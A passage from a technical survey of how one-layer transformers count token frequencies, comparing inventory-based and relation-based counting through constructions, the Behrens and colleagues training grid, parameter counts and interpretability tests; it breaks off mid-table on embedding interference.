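The solution works only for the last position, since attention at each position covers only that token and the ones before it. At the second D in A B D D B B, the average covers four tokens and has 2/4 in the D entry. The neuron multiplies this by the full length, 6, and returns 3, although there are only two Ds. If attention covered the whole sequence, the same weights would give the right count at every position and solve the histogram task. Either way, the sequence length is built into the network, and Yehudai and colleagues state that their theorem covers only inputs of one fixed length.

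### Reading the largest entry

In the most-frequent-element task, the model must output the highest count of any token. The attention step can stay the same, with d = T, one-hot embeddings and a query matrix of zero, so that the last position receives the counts of all tokens. But the residual connection cannot mark which count to read, because the most frequent token may not be the last one in the sequence, so the feed-forward layer has to compare the counts.

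Yehudai and colleagues state that one hidden layer of width proportional to T² can extract the maximum, citing an earlier result about ReLU networks. But when T is 3 or more, one hidden layer whose width depends only on T is not enough for sequences of arbitrary length. A ReLU neuron's output bends equally sharply along an entire flat surface. The maximum of the counts of A, B and C bends where the counts of A and B are equal, but only while both exceed the count of C. A single layer that outputs the count as one number cannot remove the bend where C's count is larger, and its error exceeds one half once the counts are large.

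Two hidden layers can do it with the same order of width. The first layer has T neurons that copy the counts and T(T − 1) neurons that compute ReLU(k_u − k_t), the amount by which one count exceeds another. In the second layer, the neuron for token t takes k_t and subtracts L times the sum of all the excesses over it. With the tally (1, 3, 0, 2), no count exceeds B's, so the B neuron outputs 3. The D neuron's input is 2 − 6 × 1 = −4, so it outputs 0, as do the A and C neurons, whose inputs are lower still. If two tokens tied for the highest count, both neurons would output it and the total would be double the true value. Adding 1 to k_u − k_t inside the ReLU whenever u comes before t in the vocabulary leaves only the earliest of the tied tokens.

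The first layer has T² neurons, which is 1,024 for a vocabulary of 32 tokens and would be more than 16 billion for the 128,000 tokens of Llama 3 70B. Selecting a known token's count takes only T neurons.

Adding layers avoids the need for about T² neurons. The larger of two counts a and b is ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b), so a layer of T neurons can compare the counts in pairs and keep the larger of each. Repeating this until one count remains takes log₂ T layers, rounded up, which is five for 32 tokens and seventeen for 128,000. Yehudai and colleagues consider even this growth in depth infeasible in practice. They also suggest two attention layers, where the first gives each position the count of its own token and the second attends to the position with the largest count. All these constructions need an embedding dimension of about T, and Yehudai and colleagues prove a lower bound for one attention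 layer that largely matches it.

### One counter per token in C-RASP

The RASP histogram program from the previous section is relation-based because it selects positions by comparing their tokens. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, define a more restricted language, C-RASP, that translates exactly into transformers with softmax attention and a causal mask, for inputs of any length. RASP does not translate this way because its selectors can give a position a weight of exactly zero, which softmax never does.

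The restriction affects counting. A C-RASP counting operation has the form

C(i) := #[j ≤ i] P(j)

and returns the number of positions j up to i at which the condition P holds. P may depend on position j but not on i. A program can therefore count the positions that hold a B, but it cannot directly count the positions that hold the same token as position i. Yang and Chiang mention that one could allow conditions on both i and j, because these can always be rewritten as conditions on j alone. For "the tokens at i and j are equal", the rewriting produces a separate case for each token.

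A histogram program for the letters A to D thus has four counters, one for each letter, and selects the count for the token at position i. The counts are running counts because of the causal mask. This is inventory-based counting written as a program. The conditional operation that selects the count is a convenience, and *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) leaves it out of the language because Boolean operations and comparisons can replace it.

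A program that counts correctly at every length needs at least T counters. At each position, a counter either goes up by 1 or stays the same, depending only on the token there and the current values of the counters. Those values are therefore all the program keeps about earlier tokens. The next token could be any of the T, and the program must give its correct count, so the values must determine the whole tally. With T = 4, there are 4,598,126 different tallies of at most 100 tokens, but three counters that each run from 0 to 100 have only 101³ = 1,030,301 combinations. In general, the number of tallies of up to n tokens grows like n^T, while m counters have (n + 1)^m combinations, so fewer than T counters fail once n is large enough.

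In a transformer, the counters become attention heads that spread their weight evenly over the positions so far, as in the uniform mixing above. Yang and Chiang store each variable of the program in its own pair of coordinates, one holding the value and the other its negative, so that the vectors entering layer normalisation have a mean of zero. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) give the resulting width as twice the number of variables plus a constant, and note that nearly orthogonal encodings might need less. The histogram program has T token conditions, T counters and T − 1 choices, so it needs about 6T dimensions, compared with the T that Behrens and colleagues need.

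Unlike the constructions with a built-in L, the translated network works at every sequence length. A start token precedes the sequence, so attention at position i averages over i + 1 tokens, and the network stores every count and constant divided by i + 1. To check whether B has occurred at least three times, it compares C_B/(i + 1) with 3/(i + 1). This gives the same result as comparing C_B with 3, so the network never has to recover the whole-number count.

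Inventory-based counting needs T counters because it cannot compare two positions. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C\*-RASP, with a match predicate that tests whether tokens near two positions are equal without listing the possible tokens. A counting operation that could use this test directly would need one counter for the whole vocabulary.

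## How embedding size and feed-forward width decide which algorithm can be learned

The constructions so far prove that certain weights count correctly, but not that a network trained from random weights will reach them. To test this, Behrens and colleagues trained small networks of many sizes on sequences of L = 10 tokens from a vocabulary of T = 32, and measured how often each network counted correctly.

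### The training grid

The embedding dimension d and the feed-forward width p each took fourteen values: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 23, 32, 45, 64, 91 and 128. Behrens and colleagues trained each of the six versions of the model at all 196 combinations, with five random starts per combination, for a total of 5,880 networks. They trained the embeddings together with the other weights in every network.

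Training used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 32 sequences. It ran for 500 epochs of 10,000 newly generated sequences each, so a network saw five million sequences, almost never the same one twice. A low score therefore cannot come from memorising a fixed training set. The test set had 3,000 further sequences.

The way the sequences are generated matters a good deal. If every token were an independent random draw from the 32, about 75% of positions would have a count of 1, and a network that always answered 1 would look competent. Behrens and colleagues instead build each sequence from blocks. They choose a random block length, fill the block with a random token, remove that token from the vocabulary, repeat until the sequence is full, and then shuffle it. (The procedure as printed never stops, because each round starts again at the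 last position that the previous round filled. Presumably the next round should start one position earlier.)

If each block length is drawn uniformly from 1 to the number of positions left, all ten counts are equally common. The expected number of blocks of length c in a sequence of n positions is 1/c. If this holds for shorter sequences, it also holds for n positions, because the first block has length c with probability 1/n and the remaining blocks add (n − c)/(nc) on average, for a total of 1/c. Each block of length c covers c positions, so on average one position per sequence has the answer c. A network that always gives the same answer therefore scores 10%.

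This sampling method makes sequences with many different tokens rare. A sequence has about 2.9 distinct tokens on average, whereas independent draws would give 8.7. Only one sequence in 10! = 3,628,800 has ten different tokens, so a network sees such a sequence about once in training and almost certainly never in the test. A test score of 100% is therefore almost no evidence about these sequences. This matters little when d is at least T, because other tokens then need not interfere with the count, but it matters more when d is smaller than T.

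Behrens and colleagues report the mean accuracy over the five runs and mark each combination at which at least one run reached 100% at some point in training. This criterion is generous, and even a network with no errors on 3,000 sequences could still be wrong on up to about one sequence in a thousand, at 95% confidence.

### The outcome for the six versions

Two lines divide the grid, d = T and p = T. Five of the fourteen values are 32 or more, so 70 combinations have d ≥ T and only 25 have both d ≥ T and p ≥ T. In the region where orthogonal embeddings are possible, the versions fall into two groups:

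| Version | Smallest p with an exact construction at d = T | Trained networks with d ≥ T |
|---|---|---|
| lin | T | Almost perfect roughly where p ≥ T |
| lin with softmax | T | Almost perfect roughly where p ≥ T |
| dot | 1 | Comparable to bos from p = 1 |
| dot with softmax | T | Close to 100% only where p ≥ T |
| bos | 1 | 100% or close to it, even at small p |
| bos with softmax | 1 | 100% or close to it, even at small p |

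The dot version succeeds with a single neuron because it can give all tokens a common direction and nothing forces its attention scores to add up to 1. Behrens and colleagues write down the weights. Start with T orthogonal unit vectors, and add the sum of all of them to each one. Two different tokens then have a dot product of T + 2, and two identical tokens have T + 3. With T = 32 and L = 10, attention multiplies the matches by 35 and the other tokens by 34, so the component along the common direction is

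1 + 35k + 34(10 − k) = 341 + k

for a token with count k. A bias of −341 leaves the neuron with the value k. A trained network does not need the large offset. The embeddings are linearly independent, so there are query and key matrices that give matching tokens a score of exactly 1 and all others 0, and the component is then 1 + k.

The bos version can do the same by setting the start token's embedding to zero. With softmax, however, the start token is required, and its share of the attention encodes the count.

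For dot with softmax, the interval argument about sequences of identical tokens has already excluded p = 1. A similar argument excludes it for both lin versions. Swapping the two letters throughout any sequence of As and Bs leaves every count unchanged. In a lin network the multipliers do not depend on the tokens, so each position contributes its fixed multiplier times the component of A or B along the neuron's weight vector. The activations for a sequence and its swapped partner therefore always average to one fixed midpoint.

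In one such pair, A B B B B B and B A A A A A, the answer at the first position is 1. In another, A A A A A A and B B B B B B, it is 6. With one neuron, the activations that produce a given answer form an unbroken interval, so the intervals for 1 and 6 would both have to contain the midpoint that the two pairs share. This is impossible because one activation can't produce two answers. A lin network with p = 1 therefore fails at any d, whatever the embeddings.

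Feed-forward width also limits the lin versions, and a larger embedding cannot remove this limit. The feed-forward layer projects each mixed token to p numbers, and because the mixing weights don't depend on the tokens, projecting before mixing would give the same result. A lin network with d = 128 and p = 16 can therefore compute only what one with d = 16 and p = 16 can. In effect, it has to fit 32 tokens into 16 dimensions. The dot versions avoid this limit because attention compares the full d-dimensional embeddings before the feed-forward layer compresses anything.

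These arguments are conclusive for p = 1. For widths from 2 to 31, the evidence that the lin versions and dot with softmax fail is experimental.

### Counting the parameters

Behrens and colleagues support their claim that relation-based counting is more economical with a plot of accuracy against the number of parameters. The earlier comparison of lin and dot, in which lin came out smaller, extends to all six versions. A network of this kind has

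Td + M + p(d + L + 1) + L

parameters. The term Td is the embedding table, and M is L² for the lin versions and 2d² for the others, which have a query and a key matrix of d × d numbers each. The rest belongs to the feed-forward and output layers. For the smallest exact constructions with orthogonal embeddings, at T = d = 32 and L = 10, this gives:

| Version | p | Embeddings | Mixing | Feed-forward and output | Total |
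|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lin, lin with softmax | 32 | 1,024 | 100 | 1,386 | 2,510 |
| dot | 1 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 53 | 3,125 |
| bos, bos with softmax | 1 | 1,056 | 2,048 | 53 | 3,157 |
| dot with softmax | 32 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1,386 | 4,458 |

Among networks with dot-product attention, counting with one neuron saves 1,333 parameters. Dot still needs 615 more than lin, because its query and key matrices have more parameters than the 31 neurons they replace.

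Whether the dot or the lin network needs more parameters depends on T and L. With d = T, the dot network needs T² − TL − L² + L + 1 more parameters than the lin network. This difference is negative, so dot needs fewer, when T is less than roughly 1.6 times L. At L = 10, dot needs fewer parameters at T = 15 (711 against 725) but more at T = 16. At T = 32, dot needs more at L = 20 but fewer at L = 21.

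The original claim is right if it refers to the algorithm alone. In the dot construction, the query and key matrices are scaled identity matrices, so the algorithm hardly uses their 2,048 parameters. If the mixing step were fixed in advance in both networks, relation-based counting would need 1,077 parameters and inventory-based counting 2,410. But a network that has to learn its attention matrices includes all their parameters, whether or not the solution needs them.

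Each point in the plot is one trained network from the grid, and Behrens and colleagues mark the best accuracy at each parameter count. Dot, bos and bos with softmax reach high accuracy with fewer parameters than the other three versions. Given the totals above, their advantage over lin cannot come from the smallest networks with d = T.

One possibility is that lin networks need more than the minimum size before training works well. At d = p = 45, the next step of the grid, a lin network already has 4,070 parameters. The other possibility is that the embeddings are smaller than the vocabulary, since versions with dot-product attention work better with such embeddings. By the formula Behrens and colleagues derive for that case, bos with softmax can count exactly with d = 8 and p = 1, which takes only 421 parameters.

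In theory, dot without softmax can work with d = 12 if p = 32 and the embeddings overlap as little as mathematically possible. Such a network has 1,418 parameters, but it counts by inventory. The plot compares architectures, each at its best combination of d and p, so a dot network shown there with few parameters does not necessarily use the relation-based method.

### Other vocabularies, lengths and embeddings

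If the vocabulary size T sets the boundary in the grid, the boundary should move when T changes. Behrens and colleagues repeated the experiment at T = 64, again with L = 10 and five runs, on a coarser grid of powers of two from 2 to 128. The same pattern appeared, with the transition at the new vocabulary size. Changing the sequence length to L = 15 did not move the boundary, as expected from the constructions, because neither d ≥ T nor p ≥ T involves L.

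Outside the successful region, accuracy was lower at L = 15 than at L = 10. This is partly because the task is harder at L = 15. There are fifteen possible answers instead of ten, and under uniform mixing the activations for neighbouring counts are 1/15 apart instead of 1/10. The training budget was the same at both lengths, so too little training may also explain part of the difference.

Behrens and colleagues also froze the embeddings at random values and trained only the other weights. When d was below T, this made the networks perform worse, and the drop was largest for bos with softmax. At those sizes, the trained embeddings must have had a useful arrangement that random ones lack.

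There is less reason to expect a loss when d ≥ T, because random embeddings are then linearly independent with probability 1. For any linearly independent embeddings, there is a direction along which every token has a component of 1, and a set of T directions along each of which only one token has a nonzero component. The lin and dot constructions therefore all have counterparts with frozen random embeddings, although the query and key matrices must do part of what the orthogonal embeddings did.

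The five runs at one size sometimes reached different accuracies depending on their starting weights, even though they were trained on the same kind of data. The spread was especially large for bos with softmax when d and p were both below T, where this version can still get close to 100%. A mean over five runs hides this spread. The best run is the better guide to what accuracy a size permits, while the mean is more useful for estimating what a single run is likely to reach.

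### What a network can represent and what training finds

A construction proves that, for a given d and p, some weights solve the task on every input. An impossibility argument, like the one about swapped letters, proves that no such weights exist. The accuracy grid records only what Adam found in five attempts with one learning rate and one amount of training. A successful run strongly suggests that good weights exist at that size, although it tests only a sample of inputs. An unsuccessful run doesn't settle whether they exist.

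Some results are clearly due to training. Adding neurons can never reduce what a network can compute, because the extra neurons' weights can be zero. Yet the best accuracy of the dot version fell from 100% to about 99% when p rose to T. Inventory-based counting also becomes possible at that width, and Behrens and colleagues suspect that some networks mix the two methods. They leave open whether training tends to produce the method that takes more memory when the memory is available.

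Trained networks can also be slightly less accurate than a construction that fits their size. The best bos network with softmax, p = 2 and d = 45 reached 99.9% accuracy, although one neuron and d = 32 are enough for an exact solution. A network with dot-product attention, softmax and d = p = 32, the same size as the inventory construction, reached 99.47%, or about 160 wrong answers on 3,000 sequences of ten tokens.

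Some solutions exist in theory but are unlikely to be learned. Behrens and colleagues describe embeddings that fit any number of tokens into two dimensions if the network computes with unlimited precision, but they call it unrealistic to expect a learning process with finite precision to find them. Yehudai and colleagues also show that solutions exist for deeper transformers with d below T, but these require such large weights that they call them "virtually unlearnable". They derive this from a bound on the weights, so it is a theoretical reason to expect training to fail.

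In preliminary runs that replaced the fixed list of tokens with arbitrary objects, none of the one-layer models that Behrens and colleagues tried learned to count perfectly. They infer that counting with an unlimited vocabulary requires at least two layers. They may well be right, but the failed runs alone cannot establish this.

### How the claims changed between 2024 and 2025

*Counting on Algorithmic Capacity*, an early workshop version by Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborova, compared only two ways of mixing tokens, attention and a fixed linear mixture. According to its abstract, the choice between them leads to "drastically different algorithmic strategies", and the feed-forward block acts as a memory whose necessary size depends on the type of mixing.

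Behrens and colleagues refined this division in a July 2024 preprint, which they also presented at an ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how trained networks compute internally). Whether a network can use relation-based counting or has to use inventory-based counting depends on softmax and the start token as well as on whether attention is present.

By 2025 the constructions had become formal propositions. Behrens (2025) gives one for bos with softmax in *Phase transitions between mechanisms in small models of transformers*, a set of slides for a summer school in Cargèse. It states that if d ≥ T > 2, L ≥ 2 and p = 1, some configuration of weights solves the task with 100% accuracy. Behrens also summarises inventory-based counting with the phrase "p=T is enough", whereas the preprint had described T hidden neurons as a requirement.

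In their published abstract, Behrens and colleagues describe two "theoretical counting strategies". That wording fits the propositions, which prove that weights implementing the strategies exist. The slides separately show the regimes in which networks can learn perfect solutions, using the same grid, now divided into four regions. Two regions are named after the algorithms. The other two cover networks that succeed with d below T, either because their embeddings overlap very little or because softmax suppresses the overlap.

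## Telling the two algorithms apart inside a trained network

The accuracy grid shows the sizes at which training succeeds, but two networks with the same accuracy can count in different ways. Finding out how a trained network counts requires inspecting its weights and activations, or giving its feed-forward layer inputs for which the two algorithms would produce different answers.

### What each algorithm predicts

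Evidence can come from the attention weights, the feed-forward layer's response to changes in the mixed token, and the matrix W₁, which holds the hidden neurons' incoming weights. The singular values of W₁ measure how strongly it scales its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and the number of nonzero singular values is its rank.

| Evidence | Relation-based counting | Inventory-based counting |
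|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Must differ between matching and different tokens | May compare tokens or ignore them |
| The predicted count follows | One direction, the same for every token | The amount of the position's own token |
| W₁ in the simplest construction | One nonzero singular value | T equal singular values |

A network whose attention weights don't depend on the tokens cannot be using relation-based counting. Attention that compares tokens is consistent with both algorithms, because the inventory-based construction for dot with softmax also compares them.

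### A start token and two hidden neurons

Behrens and colleagues closely examined three trained networks, all with T = 32 and L = 10. One is the bos network with softmax, d = 45 and p = 2, which reached 99.9% accuracy. It is the best of all their runs with two hidden neurons, so it shows what such a network can learn rather than what a typical run produces.

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product after scaling each to length 1. In this network, the cosine similarities between embeddings of different tokens cluster around one value, and those between a token and the start token cluster around another. Relation-based counting needs something like this, because the attention scores should depend on whether two tokens match and not on which tokens they are.

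Attention to the start token varies with a token's count, so the start token's column in the attention table works as a proxy for the count. In the trained network, matching tokens receive less attention than different ones, which is the reverse of the construction, so the start token's share should rise with the count instead of falling.

To test the feed-forward layer by itself, Behrens and colleagues gave it artificial mixed tokens of the form

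α e(BOS) + (1 − α) e(D) + e(B)

where B is the position's own token and α is the start token's share. In the one-neuron construction, the activation for this input is α(T − 1) + 1, whichever letters stand in for B and D. The trained layer behaved similarly. Its predicted count changed with α, and the result was much the same when Behrens and colleagues repeated the test with other letters.

This is good evidence that the layer depends on the start token's share and little else. It is weaker evidence about a choice between algorithms, because a layer with two neurons is too small to store a list of 32 tokens, so relation-based counting was the only one of the two it could implement.

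### Artificial mixtures of three letters

The other two networks have no start token. One is the dot network with softmax and d = p = 32 that reached 99.47%, and the other is a lin network with softmax and d = p = 64, which reached 100%.

In the lin network, each position attends to itself with a weight of about 0.16 and to every other position with about 0.09, whereas the construction uses 0.1 everywhere. The learned weights make the position's own token stand out more clearly in the mixed token. With orthogonal embeddings, the own token has a coefficient of at least 1.16 and any other token has at most 0.81, compared with 1.1 and 0.9 under uniform weights. However, the step between neighbouring counts is slightly smaller, at 0.09 instead of 0.1.

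In the dot network, the higher attention weights on matching tokens might suggest relation-based counting. The feed-forward layer gives a different picture. Behrens and colleagues fed it mixtures

α_B e(B) + α_C e(C) + α_D e(D) + R

in which the three coefficients add up to 1, as they would after softmax, and R is the embedding of B, C or D, standing in for the residual connection. In both networks the predicted count depended strongly on the coefficient of the token in R and only weakly on the other two. When R changed from B to C, the prediction followed the coefficient of C instead.

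The coefficients in each mixture always add up to 1, so a layer that read one shared direction would have given the same output for every mixture. Both networks therefore read the tokens separately. This was the only option for lin. The dot network is more informative because its feed-forward layer still has to look up the right token, even though its attention compares tokens.

The test covers three of the 32 letters, and the constructions would not depend on the other two coefficients as long as their neurons stayed inactive. Behrens and colleagues conclude that the layer has stored the embeddings in its weights and so needs at least T neurons. The mixtures support the claim that the embeddings are stored in the weights, but they do not show that each token has its own neuron.

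Another experiment suggests that a single neuron often does not carry a token's count. The researchers gave trained lin networks with softmax sequences of k copies of one token and L − k copies of another, and plotted the output scores against k. If one neuron carried the count, each score would be a straight line, because every extra copy raises the activation by about the same amount. The neuron could bend the line only by switching off, and then all the counts at which it was off would get identical scores. Some networks, including some with 100% accuracy, have curved scores, so several of their neurons must together represent one token's count.

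### When both algorithms fit

Networks with d and p both at least T are harder to interpret because dot, bos and bos with softmax can implement either algorithm at these sizes, and which one they use cannot be determined from their accuracy. The accuracy of the best dot networks drops by one point as p grows to T, which might be because they mix the two algorithms. The drop amounts to about 300 more wrong answers on 3,000 test sequences, too many to attribute to sampling, but difficulty training wider layers could also cause it.

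Behrens and colleagues therefore computed the singular values of W₁ for every network of this size with at least 99% accuracy. In the versions that can only count by inventory, there is a clear drop between the 32 largest singular values and the surplus ones. In the versions that can count either way, this drop is less pronounced. The largest singular value is often much larger than the next ones, as relation-based counting would predict, but there is still a small dip after the 32nd. Behrens and colleagues leave open which algorithm these networks use, or whether the networks superimpose the two, though their conclusion refers a little more boldly to "features of superimposed mechanisms".

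Singular values are a poor way to tell the two algorithms apart. W₁ has at most min(d, p) of them, so a drop after the 32nd can appear only when both d and p exceed 32, which is true of 16 of the 25 combinations in the grid.

A more serious problem is that the singular values do not determine the algorithm. In the inventory construction with uniform mixing and orthogonal embeddings of length 1, we can add the sum of all 32 embeddings to every column of W₁ and change the biases from −1 to −3 without changing any activation, because every mixed token has a dot product of 2 with that sum. This raises the largest singular value from 1 to 33 and leaves the other 31 at 1. The network still counts purely by inventory, but it now has the dominant singular value expected of relation-based counting.

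A relation-based network can also be mistaken for an inventory-based one. Suppose attention in a dot network gives matching tokens a weight of 1/L and all others zero, so that at a position with token s and count k, the mixed token is (1 + k/L) e(s). Suppose also that 32 neurons each read one embedding, with no bias and identical output weights. W₁ then has 32 equal singular values, as it would in an inventory. But attention has already compared the tokens, and the output layer receives only the sum of the activations, which measures the mixed token's component along the direction all tokens share.

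Even the scale of W₁ is arbitrary. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the singular values of W₁ but leaves every output the same. Such symmetries are also one reason trained weights need not match the constructions exactly.

### An intervention that would separate them

Much interpretability research uses causal interventions, changing a value inside the network and observing the effect on the output. Behrens and colleagues contrast this with their own approach, which relies on explicit constructions and on how accuracy varies with network size. Their artificial mixtures are a small intervention of this kind, but they report them for networks whose size or architecture had already largely settled which algorithm was in use. The same test on a dot network with d and p at least T would be far more informative.

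Consider a B in A B D D B B, and suppose that attention gives each match a weight of 1/6 and every other token zero. The mixed token is then 1.5 e(B). A relation-based network reads the total of all coefficients, while an inventory-based network with a bias of −1 reads only the coefficient of B. Two edits pull these apart:

| Mixed token at the B | Total of coefficients | Relation-based answer | Inventory-based answer |
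|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 e(B), unchanged | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 e(B) + 0.333 e(C) | 1.833 | 5 | 3 |
| 1.167 e(B) + 0.333 e(C) | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |

Adding some of another token should raise the relation-based answer and leave the inventory-based one unchanged. Moving some weight from B to C while keeping the total constant should change the inventory-based answer and leave the relation-based one unchanged. A network that combined the algorithms might give intermediate answers, or use one algorithm for some tokens and the other for the rest. For bos with softmax, the corresponding test would vary the start token's share and the share of the token being counted, one at a time.

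The test has a weakness, because the feed-forward layer may respond oddly to inputs it did not meet in training. In this example, attention would never put any C into the mixed token at a B. Running the same edits on networks whose algorithm is known would help. Behrens and colleagues have published code with the hand-set weights of their constructions, which could serve as such a control. Compiled networks could serve too. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler that turns human-readable programs into transformer weights. One of their example programs computes token frequencies, and they propose compiled networks as a ground truth for testing interpretability methods.

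Replacing the learned attention weights with uniform ones would be a less decisive test. Relation-based counting would fail, but inventory-based counting might fail too if the output layer had adjusted to unequal weights, as in the dot model with softmax.

### Positional and semantic solutions

In an appendix to *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) give direct evidence that one architecture can hold two different solutions to the histogram task. They trained a one-layer transformer with softmax, layer normalisation and positional embeddings on a vocabulary of 15 tokens. They fixed some weights at zero so that attention could use only the positions in one solution and only the tokens in the other, and trained the remaining weights on 35,000 sequences. Both kinds of network reached about 99.9% accuracy on 15,000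 test sequences, averaged over ten runs.

In the positional solution, attention is almost the same for every input. Each position gives itself about 42% of the weight and every other position 6% or 7%. (Cui and colleagues state a sequence length of 15, but their printed tables have ten positions, and the rows add up to about 100%.) Their model has no residual connection around attention, so the large weight on the position itself presumably marks which token to count. This is the substitute for the residual connection described earlier, which this model learned in training. The feed-forward layer then does the counting, as in the lin networks.

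In the semantic solution, attention favours matching tokens. In one example, B occurs six times, and each B gives 15% of its attention to every B and 3% to every other token, so the matches receive about 90% in total. C occurs twice, and each C gives 28% to every C, or about 56% in total. A token that occurs once gives itself roughly a third. The total weight on the matches therefore encodes the count, much as it does in dot with softmax.

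Semantic attention differs from relation-based counting, however. Without a start token, softmax removes the count from any direction that all tokens share. Layer normalisation may change this, because it rescales each vector by an amount that depends on the blend. The appendix includes no test of how the feed-forward layer uses the result.

Cui and colleagues then checked whether the two solutions survive without the restrictions. They added a little noise to all the weights, released the frozen ones, and trained for another 100 epochs with plain stochastic gradient descent. The weights moved about 0.6 in the positional case and 0.5 in the semantic case, compared with roughly 160 in the original training, and the attention patterns remained positional and semantic, respectively. So the same architecture trained on the same data can end up with either solution. The small movement doesn't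 prove that there is a barrier between them, since gradients are weak when a network is already almost always right. The experiment also doesn't show which solution a network would find if it were trained without restrictions from the start.

The main part of their paper studies a simplified attention layer with random Gaussian inputs rather than the histogram task. In that setting, the solution with the lowest training loss switches from positional to semantic as the number of training examples grows relative to the embedding dimension. If counting networks behave similarly, the algorithm they learn depends on the amount of data as well as on d and p. The accuracy grid could not show this because every network in it had the same training budget.

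### Networks that convert into programs

Another approach is to restrict the network so that its algorithm is readable. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen train transformers whose components can only perform operations that have an exact counterpart in Python, then convert the trained networks into code.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* shows part of a program learned for the histogram task. At a position holding the token 4, an attention rule selects every position that also holds a 4, and a second operation adds 1 for each. This is relation-based counting without softmax, because attention compares the tokens and produces the count. But the rule has separate branches for different tokens, so the network also stores a list of its vocabulary. That list is in the attention rule, whereas Behrens and colleagues' inventory is in the feed-forward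 layer.

The code makes it possible to check the count separately from the answer. Given seven 4s, the program counts seven correctly and then outputs six, the largest label in its training data. The researchers also ran a second network with the same settings on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven tokens from six symbols, and it got 42 wrong. Each of the 42 contained a token that occurred six or seven times, which is true of only 222 sequences in the set. Six was among the available labels, so a missing label cannot explain all the errors. After the researchers added examples with large counts to the training data, five retrained networks answered every sequence correctly.

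Finding a correct count inside a network is not enough to show that the output uses it correctly. In their analysis of frequency ranking, the program should output 4 3 1 for the input 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, but it outputs 4 4 1. At the second position it holds a correct count of the 4s. Without that count, the score for the right answer, 3, is slightly higher than the score for 4 (15.894 to 15.797). Including the count lowers the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445, so the program outputs 4.

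These results describe networks trained under a restriction that allows them to be converted into readable code, and an ordinary transformer may learn something else. The conversion can also change what a network does. In an addition task, one network got 90.50% of whole answers right at an intermediate stage of training, while the program extracted from it got 14.16%.

### Recovering programs from ordinary transformers

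In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) work with transformers trained in the standard way. They first rewrite a small GPT-2-style network as a program in a dialect of RASP. The translation is exact if a linear map can replace each layer normalisation. The program can be very large, so they remove parts that barely affect the output and replace learned matrices with simple operations where possible. They accept a program if it agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs.

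In their "counting" task, the network receives two numbers, such as 12 and 16, and writes out 12 13 14 15 16, which is different from the histogram task. The closest match to token counting is finding the most frequent character in a string. For that task, a one-layer and a four-layer network translated into programs of 56 and 16,201,616 lines, and both programs shrank to three lines. Attention builds a tally of the characters, and the character with the largest share gets the highest score. This tally is the first half of inventory-based counting. The second half, reading out a number, is unnecessary because the answer is the character itself.

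The program extracted for a bracket task comes closer to using a number. The network must predict which symbols may come next in a string of matched brackets nested at most four deep. The program averages over all tokens so far, including the start token. It allows another opening bracket when the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the start token's share. The start token's share is the unit for converting the other shares back into counts, as in the constructions with softmax. Huang and colleagues inferred this threshold rule from the step's responses to 11 sample inputs, so it is less certain than the rest of the program.

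They also found two programs for copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring characters repeats. One stores statistics on triples of characters in a variable with T³ entries, while the other uses only selection and averaging by attention. Copying, like counting, can therefore be done with either a large table in the feed-forward layer or comparisons in attention.

The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where some trained network also worked on inputs longer than those it was trained on, and failed on the three where none did. A histogram network whose weights encode a fixed input length may therefore be hard to analyze with this method. The method also assumes softmax attention, so it would not apply directly to the dot networks without softmax, whose algorithm is still an open question.

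*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without extracting that algorithm. The method makes variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its behaviour, and then compares the internal representations. If the networks share an algorithm, the representations of a variant of the first should be no closer to the first network's than to the second's. The score is 1 when the two networks are indistinguishable in this sense and 0 when each network is always closer to its own variants.

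The score was calibrated on six hand-coded solutions to a task that asks whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four solutions sort the numbers and two count to detect duplicates. With 100 variants of each solution, the average score was 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. The method can therefore detect a large difference between algorithms, at least in a test where the right answer is known.

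The same comparison could place a trained dot network between hand-built relation-based and inventory-based networks. It would have to include the hidden neurons' activations, because the two algorithms can have the same attention weights and mixed tokens and differ only in how the feed-forward layer processes those tokens.

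## Exact counting with fewer embedding dimensions than tokens

Most of the exact constructions so far use orthogonal embeddings, so they need at least as many embedding dimensions as tokens. Yet some trained networks with fewer dimensions than tokens (d < T) counted almost perfectly. Because counts are whole numbers, a network's reading can be slightly off and still give the right count, as long as it is closer to that count than to any other.

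Suppose e(B) is orthogonal to e(A) but has a dot product of 0.3 with e(D). Adding up the embeddings of A B D D B B and projecting the sum onto e(B) gives 3 + 2 × 0.3 = 3.6. For A B A A B B, which also has three Bs, the same projection gives 3. The extra 0.6 is interference from the two Ds.

*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2025) gives a formula for this effect. For unit vectors u and v, the dot product of au + bv with u is a + b(u · v), so the error b(u · v) grows with b. In the histogram task, b is the other token's count, so one overlapping token that occurs many times can cause as much error as many different ones.

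An output layer could learn to treat any reading from 3 to 3.6 as a count of three, because four Bs give at least 4. Low counts are harder because they leave more positions for other tokens. B D D D D D has one B and a reading of 2.5, while B B A A A A has two Bs and a reading of 2. The sequence with fewer Bs has the higher reading, so no threshold can put both on the correct side.

### When neighbouring ranges meet

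The mutual coherence μ of a set of unit-length embeddings is the largest absolute dot product between two different ones. If a token occurs k times in a sequence of length L, each of the other L − k tokens changes the reading by at most μ in either direction. The reading therefore lies between k − (L − k)μ and k + (L − k)μ. For L = 6 the ranges are:

| Count | Range for μ = 0.1 | Range for μ = 0.2 |
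|---|---|---|
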